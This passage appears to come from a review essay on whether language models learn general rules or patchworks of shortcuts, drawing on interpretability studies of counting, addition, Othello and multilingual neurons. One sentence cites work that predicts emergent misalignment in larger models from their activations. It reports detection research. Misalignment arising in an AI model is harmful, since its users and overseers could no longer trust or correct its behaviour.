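For large models, Kumar and colleagues give examples of inconsistent behavior. GPT-3 correctly added up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts, but in three attempts at adding up 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it always answered 10 instead of 9. They take this as a sign that it counted different objects with different mechanisms. That is possible, but six answers from a 2020 model can't establish it, because a single shared mechanism could also be sensitive to the surrounding words. Kumar and colleagues grant that such signs fade in larger models, but reply that the fracture may still be there. If so, only examining the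 models' internals could confirm or refute the hypothesis.

Some evidence from inside language models suggests the opposite of fracture, at least for language. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes a comparison of successive model generations in which newer models used more of the same neurons for different languages. Disabling these shared neurons did disproportionate damage, so they seem to carry meaning that doesn't depend on the language. This sharing might help explain why newer models reason better. But newer models also differ in size, data and training, so the comparison doesn't show that sharing caused the improvement.

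### Using internals to predict failures

If a model's internals show which rule it has learned, they should help predict where it will fail. Li and Webb's study comes close to showing this. Accuracy on ordinary prompts couldn't distinguish the networks that would fail the reversed test, but the flip rate fell as the shortcut became more available. However, Li and Webb compared groups of networks and had designed the shortcut themselves. Predicting how a single model will fail, without knowing its shortcut in advance, is much harder.

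Vafa and colleagues measured learning behavior instead of activations. They fine-tuned Othello models on small artificial tasks and checked whether the models treated identical boards alike and different boards differently. Models that did so tended to learn new tasks about the board better, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.97. This is encouraging, but they compared only five types of network. In a related result, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues used activations to predict emergent misalignment in larger models.

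Outsiders can't examine the weights of the strongest models of 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so they can't check whether these models represent rules more abstractly than older ones did.

### How far small models are a guide

The modular-addition network is good evidence that gradient descent can find an exact rule, but we can't infer much from it about how often that happens. It was trained on one task, with a penalty on large weights and thousands of passes through the same data. A chatbot learns many tasks at once and sees most of its training text only a few times. Nanda and colleagues warn that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that their measurements apply only to small networks on one task.

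Llama and Haiku are models that people used, but the versions studied date from 2024 or earlier, and researchers tested their arithmetic in a single pass. Current models often write out their steps or run code, which changes what the internals have to do. Adding in columns requires only 200 facts, the sum of every pair of digits with and without a carried 1, and a procedure for moving from column to column. A model that has memorized those facts and follows the procedure in writing can add numbers of any length, even if its internals are a patchwork of shortcuts.

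### When a patchwork is as good as a rule

On a small, closed task, a patchwork of shortcuts that covers every case is as good as a rule. A table of all 12,769 sums would give the same answers as Nanda's network. The difference matters when there are too many cases to cover. A model could practice on all 810,000 pairs of three-digit numbers, but there are about 8 × 10³⁹ pairs of 20-digit numbers. Nearly every pair of that length will be new to the model, so it has to combine the pieces it has learned correctly in ways it has never practiced.

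The two can also differ under further training, as Kumar's comparison with copied software suggests. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) similarly argues, in theoretical terms, that two representations can be equivalent on all observed data and still differ once someone intervenes on the system.

A patchwork is also harder to test. If a model fails on one problem in 10,000, a test of 1,000 random problems has a 90% chance of missing the fault. Knowing how the model works makes the search much shorter. Someone who knows that Haiku adds by combining a rough estimate of the sum with its last digit would skip random sums and try long numbers, where the estimate is most likely to be off by ten.
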